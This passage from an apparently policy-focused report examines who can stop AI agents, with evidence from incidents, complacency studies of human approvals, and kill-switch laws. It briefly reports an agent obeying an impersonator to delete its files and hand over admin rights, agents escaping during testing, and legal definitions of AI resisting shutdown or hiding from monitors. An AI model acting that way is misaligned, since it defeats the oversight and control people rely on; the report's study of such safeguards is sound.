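People who use a stop control also need to know that it has worked. In 2013, smoke filled a carriage at Holland Park station in London, and passengers pulled the alarm. They saw no response and couldn't open the doors, so about thirteen of them, including children, climbed out between the carriages onto the track. In a similar incident at Clapham Common in 2023, about 100 of some 500 passengers got themselves off a train that was partly in a tunnel. Perez concludes that the alarm worked as designed in both cases, but nobody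 told the passengers that staff had received it. A clerk who presses an AI stop button and sees nothing happen might likewise do something rash, such as pulling out a network cable that other systems need. The screen should confirm at once what has stopped and who is coming to help.

Trained professionals also fail to stop when they should. Airline rules require pilots to abandon a landing if the approach is unstable, for example because the aircraft is too fast or too high. Perez cites a 2017 Flight Safety Foundation study, which found that pilots abandoned the landing in only about 3% of unstable approaches, even though they had the training, the authority and a clear rule. Most landings from unstable approaches end safely, so pilots may conclude from experience that the rule is too strict.

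Staff can also mistake a real alarm for a familiar nuisance. In 2014, operators at a DuPont chemical plant in La Porte, Texas, blamed high-pressure alarms on a common problem with condensed liquid. The actual cause was a toxic chemical, and its release killed four workers. A bank clerk who sees harmless glitches from an AI agent every day could similarly dismiss a serious one.

Toyota's assembly lines use a less drastic control. A worker who pulls the cord beside the line first summons a team leader, and the line stops only if the problem hasn't been solved by the time the car reaches the end of the workstation. Workers can therefore raise a doubt without necessarily stopping production. This design suits car assembly because a fault can usually wait a minute, and it would suit many office AI systems for the same reason.

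### Robotaxis and emergency crews

Robotaxis are the most obvious example of AI systems that non-experts need to stop. California requires companies to prepare a plan for police and fire crews before putting driverless cars on the state's roads. The plan must explain how to reach a remote operator at any time, how to tell whether the car is driving itself, whether and how to switch off self-driving mode, and how to remove the car from the road safely. A state law passed in 2024 also lets emergency officials tell a company to keep its cars out of an area, and gives the company two minutes to instruct its fleet.

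Those controls mostly depend on the company answering quickly, and fire crews have sometimes needed something faster. San Francisco's transport agencies told state regulators that in January 2023 a car run by the company Cruise drove towards hoses at an active fire. The firefighters couldn't stop it until they smashed its front window. A large external button might have let them stop it, but it would also have let any passer-by halt the car in traffic.

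In the summer of 2023, activists who opposed robotaxis in San Francisco discovered that they could immobilise a car by placing a traffic cone on its bonnet, and they posted videos encouraging others to do the same. This is the clearest known case of the public deliberately stopping AI systems that were working properly. The stops were easy to reverse, since someone only had to remove the cone.

The worst accident happened in San Francisco in October 2023, when a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi hit her and stopped, then tried to pull over and dragged her about six metres. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits. Pulling over is usually the safest thing a faulty car can do, but a bystander could have seen that this one needed to stay still. In some office systems, a clerk may likewise know something about the customers that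 makes the standard shutdown procedure dangerous.

No published study appears to measure how quickly trained crews can stop a robotaxi or how often they disable one by mistake. The cases above show what can go wrong, but not how often.

### Pranks, sabotage, extortion and theft

Pranks and protests are the most likely misuses of a stop control that strangers can reach. AI tools inside a bank or hospital would have fewer strangers near them, but more people with a grudge.

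Staff have sabotaged ordinary software systems. According to the US Department of Justice, a developer named Davis Lu planted a hidden "kill switch" in his employer's network, and it locked out thousands of users worldwide when the company dismissed him in 2019. A court sentenced him to four years in prison in 2025. There is no known case of an employee abusing an official AI stop tool, but these tools are still rare.

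Attackers may also disable a stop control so that it fails when people need it. In 2017, investigators at a Saudi petrochemical plant found malicious software, later called Triton, designed to reprogram the controllers that shut the plant down safely. They discovered the attack only because it accidentally triggered a shutdown. Attackers could likewise disable an AI stop tool without anyone noticing if nobody tests it.

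There seems to be no public record of anyone threatening to press an AI stop button unless they were paid. The threat is easy to imagine, because ransomware gangs already lock companies out of their computers and charge to restore access. The sum an extortionist could demand would depend on how much the control stops. A stolen login that suspends one refund agent is worth little, but one that shuts down every agent in a hospital group could be worth a great deal.

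Perez describes a stranger who impersonated an AI agent's owner by changing their display name to match. On the stranger's instructions, the agent shut itself down, deleted its files and handed over its administrative privileges. The shutdown was probably the least harmful of the three. Permission to stop a system therefore shouldn't automatically include permission to delete its data or transfer control of it, and the stop control should verify the requester's identity without relying on the AI model's judgement.

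Someone might also stop a system or roll it back to hide what they had done with it. No such case is on record, but Waghmare and Sufi showed that it could be easy. In their database test, a rollback erased another person's entry without leaving any sign of it. A dishonest employee could do the same on purpose and claim to be making a repair.

### Safeguards and the time they cost

Most safeguards against misuse either slow down a genuine stop or prolong the outage afterwards.

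| Safeguard | Misuse it limits | Cost in a real emergency |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow scope, such as one agent's payments | All kinds | None, unless the fault lies outside the scope |
| A log that records who used the control | Pranks, spite, hidden records | Seconds to sign in |
| A separate password or badge for stopping | Theft and impersonation | Seconds, or much longer if someone has lost it |
| Two people needed to stop the system | Pranks, mistakes, stolen passwords | Minutes, or no stop if the second person is away |
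| Two people needed to restart it | Restarting too early | No delay in stopping, but a longer outage |
| Automatic restart after a set time | Long outages from needless stops | The fault may start again |

Narrow scope is the best of these because it reduces the harm from every kind of misuse and usually causes no delay. Logs are nearly as good. Perez points out that when anyone can press an escalator button, it may be impossible to find out afterwards who did. A workplace can avoid that problem with a badge reader. The log has to be stored where the person stopping or restoring the system cannot change it.

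In the example of the shop whose refund agent paid false claims, requiring two people to agree to a suspension would be worthwhile only if the second person decided quickly. A suspicious run of refunds meant a real fault about 8% of the time, false refunds cost £4,000 an hour, and a needless one-hour suspension cost £100. Each minute spent waiting for the second person therefore costs the shop about £5.30 per alarm on average. A second person who recognised every false alarm would save the shop about £92 per alarm, so they would have to decide within about 17 minutes. If they recognised only a quarter of false alarms, they would have to decide within about four minutes.

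Letting one person stop the agent and requiring two to restart it is usually better, since it doesn't delay the stop when the danger is real. If the stop was a prank, the second person can still help restart the agent quickly.

Restarting automatically after a set time is riskier, because a faulty agent can start making payments again while the engineers are asleep. When the time runs out, the control could instead alert a manager and leave the agent off.

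Restarting by habit is dangerous. Software faults paused the Therac-25, a 1980s radiotherapy machine, so often that operators got used to pressing a key to continue. Six patients received massive overdoses and three died, according to the essay *Why Human Approval Often Degrades into a Rubber Stamp* (2026). If an AI system stops needlessly every day, its operators will probably learn to restart it without checking why it stopped.

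### Experiments on people who supervise automation

People who supervise a reliable machine tend to watch it less closely. Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh tested this complacency in 1993 by asking people to do two flight tasks by hand while a computer monitored the engines. People caught about a third of the computer's failures when its reliability stayed constant and about four-fifths when it varied, apparently because they paid less attention when its performance was predictable.

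*Why Human Approval Often Degrades into a Rubber Stamp* reports that in a 1999 flight simulation by Linda Skitka and colleagues, people with an automated aid missed 41% of the problems it failed to flag, while people without the aid missed only 3% of them. The aid may still have been useful overall, since this comparison covers only the occasions when it failed.

Training has had mixed results. In a follow-up published in 2000, Skitka's team taught some participants about the tendency to over-rely on automation. Those participants became less likely to follow wrong advice, but they still missed problems that the aid hadn't mentioned. People working in pairs missed these problems as often as people working alone, which is another reason to doubt that a second clerk would make an AI system much safer.

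The largest recent experiment involved Claude Code, Anthropic's AI agent for programmers. The agent can ask its user for permission before each command, so each request gives the user a chance to stop it. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a test with 1,053 paid professional testers. Partway through a session, the experimenters replaced one ordinary permission request with a request to run a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not that the test was about how they handled permission requests.

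Testers refused only 143 of the dangerous commands (13.6%), while an automated check of the same commands blocked 937 (89%). The check blocked 800 that testers had approved and allowed only six that they had refused. Testers' refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after fifty or more requests.

Those results are alarming, but the testers were working on practice projects, where a bad command could do them no harm, and they might have taken more care with their own files. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the automated check, which it was about to make the default. Even so, the gap between 14% and 89% is too large for these limitations to account for. A clerk's task would be harder in one respect, because they would have to notice the dangerous action themselves instead of being shown it and asked for a decision.

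In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) asked 36 people to complete programming tasks with an AI agent. Sometimes the agent's code was correct, sometimes it failed a visible check, and sometimes it contained a defect that passed the checks. People readily noticed the visible failures but often missed the hidden defects while feeling highly confident. Some ran only general tests that couldn't have exposed the defect, and some saw evidence of it but misread it.

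Before the experiment, Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed 12 regular AI users. One said, "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless." Another became careful again only after the AI cited an article that did not exist. Both accounts fit the experiment, and together they suggest that how vigilant people feel is a poor guide to how well they are checking.

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) reports three user studies of people checking an agent's work. The researchers designed a new screen that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. It helped people find errors faster and made them more confident, but it did not meaningfully improve their accuracy. With a stop tool, that added confidence could do harm, because an operator who wrongly feels sure that all is well has no reason to press the button.

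### How users supervise AI agents at work

Records of everyday use show a similar loosening of control, though they are harder to interpret. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) compared new and experienced users of Claude Code.

| Behaviour | New users | Experienced users |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions in which the agent needs no approval | About 20% | Over 40% |
| Turns in which the user interrupts the agent | About 5% | About 9% |

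Anthropic's interpretation is that new users check each step in advance, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. That may be right, but the higher interruption rate doesn't prove that experienced users watch more closely, because users who approve every step can object at the next request instead of interrupting. The Decoder, a news site, read the same figures as showing that experienced users "don't intervene much more often". People who reach 750 sessions may also have differed from other users from the start.

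Users most often interrupted the agent to add technical information or correct it (32%). In 17% of cases the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7% the user already had enough help. Stopping something dangerous was not among the common reasons. These users were mostly steering the agent, so their interruptions are weak evidence of how they would behave in an emergency. Claude itself classified the reasons, which adds some uncertainty.

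Emergencies may be rare in this data. Anthropic estimated that 0.8% of the actions agents took through its public service were irreversible, such as emailing a customer. Waghmare and Sufi put more than half of the tools that change something in their least reversible class, but agents seem to use safer tools most of the time. Nearly half of the actions were software engineering, where undoing mistakes is routine. The share of irreversible actions could be much higher in a bank.

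By the summer of 2026, users were approving 97% of Claude Code's individual permission requests, and a quarter of sessions began with permission checks switched off. Most commands are harmless, so a 97% approval rate isn't careless in itself. But users rejected 39% of the plans the agent presented before starting work. Some of those rejections were probably disagreements about approach rather than responses to danger. Still, people seem to think harder about a few large decisions than about hundreds of small ones. A shop might get more from asking a clerk to review one summary of the day's unusual refunds than from asking them to approve every payment.

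*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) analysed 11,429 reviews from 2025 by 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code written by AI agents. The approval rate rose from 30.1% in each reviewer's earlier decisions to 36.8% in their later ones. It rose more between the first and last tenths of each person's reviews, from 27.9% to 42.4%. Comments per review fell by 22% as reviewers gained experience.

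Yu and colleagues can't establish whether reviewers approved more AI-written code because they were getting careless or because the code was getting better, since the study has no independent measure of code quality. They favour carelessness, mainly because reviewers commented less as they approved more. That argument is weak, since better code also needs fewer comments. They have stronger evidence that the reviewers hadn't simply become more lenient, because approval of human-written code fell in the same projects, but improving AI would produce that pattern too. The safeguards they propose are easy enough to try anyway. These are rotating the reviewers and having someone recheck a sample when a reviewer approves many changes in a row.

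### Whether an undo button makes people check less

No published experiment appears to have tested whether people check an AI agent less carefully when they know they can undo its actions. Waghmare and Sufi tested whether recovery works, but not whether having it available changes how people behave. *Task-State Governance* reviews research on complacency and on reversible software, but it treats undo as helpful to users and doesn't examine whether undo also makes them careless.

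In interviews by Dissanayake and colleagues, people said they checked less when little was at stake. An undo button lowers the stakes, so it might also lead people to check less. That would often be sensible. If a spreadsheet agent's mistakes are easy to find and reverse, nobody needs to study every cell. As with risk compensation in drug use, the tool is harmful overall only if the extra mistakes do more harm than it prevents. The danger is greatest when users wrongly think an action is reversible, or never discover a mistake they could have undone.

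In a fairly simple trial, researchers could give half of a group of clerks an undo button, plant faults in the agent's work, and record how many faults each half caught. Some of the faults should involve irreversible actions, to see whether people with the button become careless about those too. The trial would have to last weeks, because complacency grows with repeated success.

### Operators, deployers and developers

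Nearly all the evidence on complacency concerns operators. It shows that they often stop checking reliable systems and that a general warning helps only a little. None of these experiments compared people with and without a stop button, so they don't show whether having one makes operators check less. A button could even make them check more, by reminding them that faults are possible.

Giving a clerk a stop button might make managers careless. They might relax an AI agent's tests and spending limits, and cut the staff who could do its work by hand. No study has measured this. Perez provides some indirect evidence, citing a review of 41 policies that require people to oversee automated systems. The review concluded that such policies made the systems look legitimate by relying on checks that people couldn't perform. Perez also describes how a person who nominally supervises a machine can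 be blamed for its failures despite having little control over it. A manager who expects to blame the clerk has less reason to fix the agent.

Some employers have responded sensibly to operators' limits. Anthropic reports that the payroll company Gusto adopted its automated check because engineers were getting so many permission requests that they were switching them off. Replacing a human safeguard that people were avoiding with one that still worked may have reduced risk, even though people approved fewer actions.

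Developers could release less reliable models because they rely on customers to catch faults, though nobody has shown that frontline stop tools have this effect. Developers can also correct carelessness that operators can't correct by themselves. Perez describes a 2023 recall of two million Tesla cars over an automatic steering feature. Tesla sent out a software update that added warnings and restrictions to keep drivers attentive, and every car stayed in use.

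### The climber and the chalk

The philosophers Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne make a more radical argument about developers in *AI Safety*. They imagine a rock climber who is certain to fall and who, four feet up, asks for chalk to improve her grip. It would be kinder to refuse, because the chalk would help her climb higher without preventing the fall, and she would be hurt more badly.

They apply the same reasoning to AI in four steps:

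1. AI will certainly suffer a serious safety failure at some point.
2. The more powerful AI is when it first fails, the worse the result is likely to be.
3. Safety measures delay the first failure, so AI is likely to be more powerful when it comes.
4. People shouldn't do things that they expect to make matters worse.

Cappelen and colleagues present the argument that people should not make AI safer as a puzzle. They suggest counting an event as a failure only if it directly kills at least 10,000 people. A refund agent's mistakes fall far short of that, so the argument is mainly about the most powerful systems.

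The obvious reply is that failure is not certain, and whether safety measures are worthwhile depends on how much they reduce its likelihood. Suppose AI without safety measures is certain to fail and do 10 units of harm. With them, it has only a 60% chance of failing, but a failure would do 15 units of harm. Expected harm falls from 10 to 9, so the safety measures are worthwhile. If the chance of failure with them were 70%, expected harm would rise to 10.5, and they would not be worthwhile.

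Cappelen and colleagues argue that near-perfect safety is probably out of reach. Every safeguard depends on something fallible, such as a regulator, a programmer or a device that cuts the power. Causing damage is also easier than achieving precision. Even if AI helps with safety, dangerous capabilities may outpace safety measures for a while, and one such period could be enough for a catastrophe. These are good reasons to expect some failures, but they don't make a catastrophe certain, particularly if people can limit how powerful AI becomes or how widely they use it.

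Another reply is that some safety measures reduce the harm done when something goes wrong. A net reduces a climber's injuries from whatever height she falls, while chalk improves her grip and helps her climb higher. A shop's control that suspends refunds is more like the net, because it limits losses after the agent has gone wrong and doesn't make the underlying model more powerful.

A stop button could still lead to larger losses if managers responded by giving the agent more power. Suppose a shop's AI agent would pay 300 false refunds of £40 before anyone noticed, losing £12,000. A stop button that prevents 90% of the loss reduces it to £1,200. If the manager then feels safe enough to let the agent pay refunds of £4,000, the same fault costs £120,000 even with the button. A deployer can avoid this by setting the agent's spending limit separately and not raising it merely because staff can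 now stop the agent.

A third reply is that people learn from failures, so a serious accident may teach enough to prevent a worse one, even if safety measures made the first accident larger. People can learn from small failures with much less harm, and frontline staff are well placed to catch them. But if a clerk suspends a faulty agent without reporting it, the developer learns nothing, and the next shop to use the same model may not have anyone watching. Perez adds that more capable systems may avoid the kinds of misbehaviour that people would detect, so fewer small failures wouldn't necessarily mean less danger.

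## Who the law lets stop an AI system

Few laws say who may stop a running AI system, and most of those that do give the power to regulators or developers. The main exception is the European Union's AI Act, which requires some systems to have a stop control that the deployer's staff can use. Recent American proposals would give governments a way to shut AI systems down, and deployers would usually learn of a shutdown only after it happened.

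### The EU's stop button

The AI Act's strictest rules cover "high-risk" systems, such as AI that screens job applicants, scores people for credit or works as a safety part in a medical device. Article 14 requires the provider, the company that supplies such a system, to let the people overseeing the system interrupt it with a "'stop' button or a similar procedure". The system must then halt in a safe state, which the Act doesn't define.

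Article 26 covers deployers, such as a hospital that uses a high-risk system. The hospital must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, monitor the system, and keep its logs. If it has reason to think that using the system as instructed could endanger people's health, safety or rights, it must suspend its own use and tell the supplier and the national authority without undue delay.

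Together, these articles are the closest thing in law to take-home naloxone, because they give someone who works beside the system a tool, some training and the authority to act. But they don't apply yet. The EU has postponed the high-risk rules from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

The two articles also leave out many of the agents that frontline staff are likely to work with. A shop's refund agent is probably not high-risk, since refunds aren't among the uses the Act lists, so neither article would help the clerk who notices false refunds.

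Even where the articles apply, Perez finds that deployers depend heavily on the provider. The deployer monitors the system by following the provider's instructions and can't inspect the model to check them. A hospital that finds its system giving dangerous advice can switch it off but has no say in whether other hospitals keep using theirs. National authorities can order a company to withdraw a risky system within at most 15 working days, but the Act doesn't let them use the stop button.

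The duty to act can also fall on the wrong organisation. A hospital that puts its own name on a high-risk system, or substantially modifies it, normally becomes its legal provider. The company that trained the model and still runs it then only has to cooperate with the hospital and give it information and reasonable technical access. The Act requires this help for certifying the system rather than for stopping it.

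Perez proposes letting deployers see the provider's test records and requiring the authority to investigate when a deployer presents credible evidence, then give a reasoned decision by a deadline. If a hundred hospitals used the same faulty system, this could do more good than giving each one a stop button, because the first hospital to notice the fault could help protect the rest. The process would still be far too slow for faults that do their damage within hours.

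### Seven binding rules in forty documents

Perez searched forty AI laws, standards and company policies for rules about stopping, and found binding ones in only seven.

| Law | Who can stop the system or order a stop | When |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | The deployer's staff, the deployer and the provider; authorities can order withdrawal | A risk, or a breach of the rules |
| Korea, Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization | The head of any central government agency | Imminent harm to life or body |
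| Korea, Framework Act on AI | The science minister | After finding a breach of safety duties |
| Vietnam, Law on AI | Developers, providers and state agencies | A serious incident |
| China, rules on generative AI (2023) | The provider, then regulators | Illegal content, then a refusal to correct it |
| China, rules on human-like AI (2026) | The provider, then regulators | A major security threat, then a refusal to correct a violation |
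| California, AI Transparency Act | The provider, by revoking a customer's licence | The customer has removed the system's ability to label its output |

Only the EU law, Vietnam's law and the first Korean law provide a way to stop a running system. The others act on a service or on permission to use it. California's rule exists to keep labels on AI-made content and doesn't address dangerous AI.

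Seven in forty slightly understates how common such rules are. Thirteen of the forty are American state laws about companion chatbots, which address much the same problem, and counting them as one would make the figure seven in 28. Several others are voluntary standards or companies' own policies, which could hardly contain binding law. The gaps in the seven laws are a better reason for concern than their small number.

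In Korea, any central agency may request an emergency shutdown, and the developer, provider or user who receives the request must comply unless there is good cause not to. But no specific agency is responsible for preparing for shutdowns, so Perez doubts the power would work in a real emergency. None of the forty documents covers the servers, chips or power supply that a system runs on, and none specifies who may approve a restart. A hospital that stops an AI system therefore has no legal guidance on when it is safe to use the system again.

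Britain had no binding AI statute as of July 2026, and its government has refused to adopt a kill switch. British deployers can still put stop controls on their own systems, but no AI law there requires their suppliers to help.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

US Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) in the House on 23 July 2026. The details below come from the sponsors' draft, dated 13 July.

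The bill would cover a company only if it offers AI to others, for example as an online service, and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. Developing the AI system must also have taken more than $100 million worth of computing power. The Department of Homeland Security would update these definitions every year. The bill would not cover hospitals, banks or shops that only use such a system.

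A covered company would have to be able to do four things:

- stop the model from producing outputs
- end users' access to it
- suspend a particular account, user or pattern of use
- shut the system down.

When writing the detailed rules, the department would also have to consider requiring milder measures, such as slowing a system down, disabling one capability, or moving an operation that depends on the AI to a backup or an earlier version. The last of these is the bill's only reference to anything like rollback, and the department could decide not to require it. The department would also have to consider whether a measure might disrupt critical infrastructure.

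The Secretary of Homeland Security could order a company to act after a "covered incident". Such an incident is unintended behaviour that kills at least ten people or does at least $100 million of economic damage, interference with an instruction to shut down, concealment from a monitoring system, or a loss of control in which the AI pursues a goal nobody intended. The company would have to preserve the model and its records, confirm that it had carried out the order, and notify operators and users as far as practicable. It could be fined up to $20 million a day for disobeying the order and up to $2 million a day for other violations of the Act.

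The company could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours but would have to obey in the meantime. The department would then have five days to decide, and if it did not respond, the request would count as refused. The company could also go to a federal appeals court within 60 days of the order.

Deployers would get only the notice, which could arrive after the system had stopped. The bill would give them no right of appeal, although they might bear much of the cost. Perez adds that the bill sets no time limit on an order and no conditions for lifting it. An outage as long as Anthropic's withdrawal of Fable 5 could badly hurt a hospital that depended on a model. A duty to help such customers move to a backup would be valuable, but the draft leaves this help optional.

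In *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), Lieu's office presents the bill as a response to the Hugging Face break-in and to the government's awkward use of export law against Anthropic. The draft fits neither case well. The Secretary could act only after a covered incident, but the government's complaint about Anthropic's models concerned a way to bypass their safeguards that had caused no known harm. The definition of an incident also excludes anything that happens during structured testing, and OpenAI was testing its agents when they broke out. A lawyer could argue that the exclusion stopped applying once the agents reached another company's computers, but a law for emergencies shouldn't leave that open to dispute.

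The bill went to a House subcommittee and has not become law. It will lapse in early January 2027, when the current Congress ends, unless both houses pass it first.

### California's proposals

In September 2024, California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a bill that would have required developers of the largest models to be able to shut them down completely. It would also have required them to consider whether a shutdown might disrupt critical infrastructure.

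Newsom has since come to support the idea. In *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), signed on 18 September, he asked a state agency to advise by 16 November on several possible changes to the law, but the order gave nobody the power to stop an AI system. One of the possible changes was to require a kill switch for the most advanced models, with an independent organisation regularly checking that it works.

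The recommendations appeared on 18 November. According to the governor's announcement, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), developers would need verified plans for shutting down their models, and the state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. The state's power would apply when a company refused to contain a dangerous system itself, according to a CalMatters article that the Lost Coast Outpost republished as *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases* (2026). Using the state as a backstop is sensible because the developer can nearly always act faster.

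The panel behind the recommendations also wants developers to report critical safety incidents within 48 hours instead of 15 days. Faster reporting could be more useful to deployers than the kill switch, since the Australian government lacked a prompt warning after the Medicare breach. The benefit would depend on the state quickly passing warnings to the organisations at risk.

Newsom asked for action on the proposals within 30 days, as Saxena (2026) reported in *California Governor Seeks Action on AI Safety Bills Within 30 Days*. The governor-elect, Xavier Becerra, has promised to work quickly with the legislature on "real shutdown authority". On 7 December, lawmakers introduced a package of bills, none of them yet law, that includes emergency shutdown plans for unsafe AI and a temporary moratorium on AI that improves itself, according to KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark'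 AI bills* (2026).

### Who should hold the switch

The main positions differ most in what they offer the person working beside the system.

| Position | Who holds the power | What frontline staff get | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central authority (the federal bill, California) | A government department, acting through the developer | Notice, at best | It may never hear about a local fault |
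| Developer control (usual practice) | The developer | Whatever controls the developer offers | The developer can't see the deployer's records and loses money by stopping |
| Many holders (Perez) | Every company that controls part of the system | Manual controls on physical equipment | Companies have to coordinate |
| An authorised person (Microsoft's Satya Nadella) | Someone with permission to stop the model | A control, if they are the person with permission | The deployer may authorise only senior staff |

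In their published policies, developers promise little about models already in use. Perez read the policies of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI and found commitments to delay, withhold or halt development or release, but none to ensure that a running model can be stopped. In August 2026, OpenAI could not rule out that Astra, a model it was developing, had reached its highest category of hacking risk. It paused the internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security rules, but continued developing the model. But developers often do more than they promise. OpenAI reversed the update that made ChatGPT flatter users within days, and no policy or law seems to have forced it to.

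Perez would require each company that controls part of an AI system to be able to stop that part, and to do so when a regulator orders it. The companies would agree on a joint plan before the system went into use. Without legal duties, such cooperation is fragile. After the Conficker computer worm began spreading in 2008, a voluntary coalition of antivirus companies, internet registries and service providers worked to contain it. A participant recalled that the group could not force its members to do anything, because they would have left. Legal duties would help, but giving more people the power to stop a system also gives an attacker more people to impersonate.

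Microsoft's position is the most favourable to deployers. Its chief executive, Satya Nadella, argued in October 2026 that an authorised person should always be able to halt an advanced model partway through a task, as The Next Web reported. The company had published a draft code of conduct for its own models the month before. According to THE Journal, the code requires models to accept being shut down, and to give up on a task if finishing it would mean getting around the rules. The draft was not yet part of the models' training. Even when it is, training a model to accept shutdown is a weaker safeguard than a control the model can't affect. Nadella's principle also helps a clerk only if the bank authorises clerks to halt the model.

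Perez argues that "kill switch" makes stopping sound like an engineering problem, when the harder questions are who decides, on what evidence, and who is responsible if the stop fails or turns out to be a mistake. The escalator death in Somerville supports this, since the stop button was there and would have worked. But in most of the incidents in Perez's data where nobody could stop an autonomous system, there was no technical means of stopping it, so switches still need to be built.

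Much of the disagreement goes away once the emergencies are separated by size. The federal bill is for disasters that kill ten people or cost $100 million, while a clerk's control is for losses of a few thousand pounds. Clerks need that control because a government department will never hear about the false refunds in time, but they should not be able to withdraw a model from hundreds of millions of people. A country could sensibly adopt both measures, though the American proposals have so far dealt almost entirely with large disasters.

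### Naloxone's legal steps, applied to AI

Take-home naloxone needed new laws because the old ones normally kept doctors from prescribing it for use on someone else. There is no similar general ban on AI stop tools, so a shop could already give its clerks a button to suspend AI refunds. The law matters more where the developer controls the system, where staff fear the consequences of acting, or where an employer doesn't want to provide the tools.

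| Step | What it would mean for AI | Where it exists |
|---|---|---|
| Advance permission | Named staff may suspend a system when they see agreed signs, without asking first | In the EU for high-risk systems, once the rules apply; elsewhere by the employer's choice |
| Immunity | Nobody can sue over a stop made in good faith | Apparently nowhere |
| Protection from dismissal | An employer can't punish a reasonable stop | Partly, through whistleblower and workplace safety law |
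| Free supply | The stop control comes with the system | In the EU for high-risk systems, once the rules apply |
| Required training | Staff learn when to stop a system and how to work without it | In the EU for high-risk systems, though the Act doesn't say how much |

Advance permission is the easiest of these and probably the most useful. As with a standing order for naloxone, an expert decides once and other people act on that decision many times. Here the deployer's engineers would decide which signs justify a shutdown. If the developer controls the shutdown, the deployer would need the same permission in its contract.

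Supplying the stop control for free would remove the temptation to leave it out. Once the EU's rules apply, a provider can't legally sell a high-risk system there without a means of interrupting it, so deployers won't have to ask for one. The success of the open boxes of naloxone kits in West Virginia suggests that making a tool available by default can matter much more than promoting it. A stop control that an engineer has to switch on for each clerk might therefore reach very few clerks.

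The EU training requirement is better than nothing, but it is vague. AI faults vary much more than the signs of an overdose, so the half-hour of training that was enough for naloxone may not be enough for AI. Practising the work without the AI would probably help more than general warnings about trusting machines too much.

### Protection from dismissal

Most people who give naloxone aren't at work, so naloxone access laws had little reason to deal with dismissal. But a clerk or nurse deciding whether to stop an AI system probably fears dismissal most. Employers are normally liable for mistakes their staff make in the course of their work, so a customer who lost money because a bank clerk stopped a system needlessly would usually sue the bank, and the clerk is much more likely to be fired than to be successfully sued.

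Whistleblower laws offer some protection. According to Perez, California and Connecticut forbid developers of the most advanced models from retaliating against safety staff who report a specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk. California's recent recommendations would extend the state's protection to contractors and former employees. The EU applies its general whistleblower rules to reports of AI Act violations. All of these protections are for people who report problems, and none clearly extends to someone who stops a system. The two American laws also don't cover a deployer's staff.

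Older workplace safety laws may be more useful. The EU's 1989 directive on health and safety at work requires employers to make sure workers can take appropriate steps to avoid serious and imminent danger to themselves or others when they can't reach their superior. The employer may not put a worker at a disadvantage for taking those steps unless the worker was careless or negligent. Britain's Employment Rights Act 1996 also protects employees who take appropriate steps against a danger they reasonably believe to be serious and imminent.

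A nurse who suspended a system that was ordering dangerous doses would have a good argument under either law, but a clerk who suspended one that was issuing false refunds would not, because only money was at risk. No court seems to have applied these laws to someone who stopped an AI system, so even the nurse couldn't be sure of winning.

### The case for and against immunity

The argument for protecting people who stop a system in good faith is that blame makes them wait too long. Suppose a clerk expects a punishment of size k for a needless stop and of size m for failing to stop a real fault, and thinks the chance of a real fault is p. A clerk who cares only about avoiding punishment will stop the system when

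p > k / (k + m)

This has the same form as the earlier rule for when a stop is worthwhile, p > C / (C + B), where C is the loss from a needless stop and B is the loss a correct stop prevents. The clerk therefore acts at the right moment if k/m = C/B.

| Action | C | B | Right threshold | Right punishment for a needless stop, if missing a real fault counts as 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suspending refunds for an hour | £100 | £4,000 | 2.4% | 2.5 |
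| Shutting down a hospital AI system | 50 | 200 | 20% | 25 |

If an employer punishes needless stops and missed faults equally, staff learn to wait until they are 50% sure of a fault, which is much too late for both the refund agent and the hospital system. If staff have full immunity for stops but are blamed for missed faults, they learn to stop at the slightest suspicion, which is nearly right for the refund agent but quite wrong for the hospital system. Real employees also care about customers and patients, so punishment would affect them less than this, but it should push them in the same direction.

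Immunity for people who give naloxone is easy to defend because a mistaken dose does almost no harm, so hardly anyone loses a valid claim. A patient who missed treatment because a nurse needlessly shut down a hospital's AI system could have a serious claim, and immunity might leave them without compensation. If immunity covered the hospital as well as the nurse, the hospital would also have less reason to keep a fallback ready.

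Good faith can be hard to disprove, so a broad immunity law could protect a dishonest employee who restored old data to hide a theft.

It is also unclear how often fear of liability stops people from acting. The riders who walked past the man on the escalator had little to fear from the law, and pilots who continue unstable landings break a rule that requires them to stop. An immunity law would also do nothing to encourage clerks who had not heard of it. In the study that Pourtaher and colleagues cite, people who understood the law protecting callers were more likely to call for help at an overdose, though they may have differed in other ways.

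A narrower protection would keep most of the benefit. The law could shield employees from dismissal and personal liability when they follow an approved control's instructions to suspend one function of a system. The organisation would remain liable to anyone harmed, which would give it a reason to choose controls that do little harm when used by mistake. For a full shutdown, employees would be protected only if they had reasonable grounds. A similar test applies on British railways, where passengers who use an emergency alarm commit an offence only if they lack reasonable cause.
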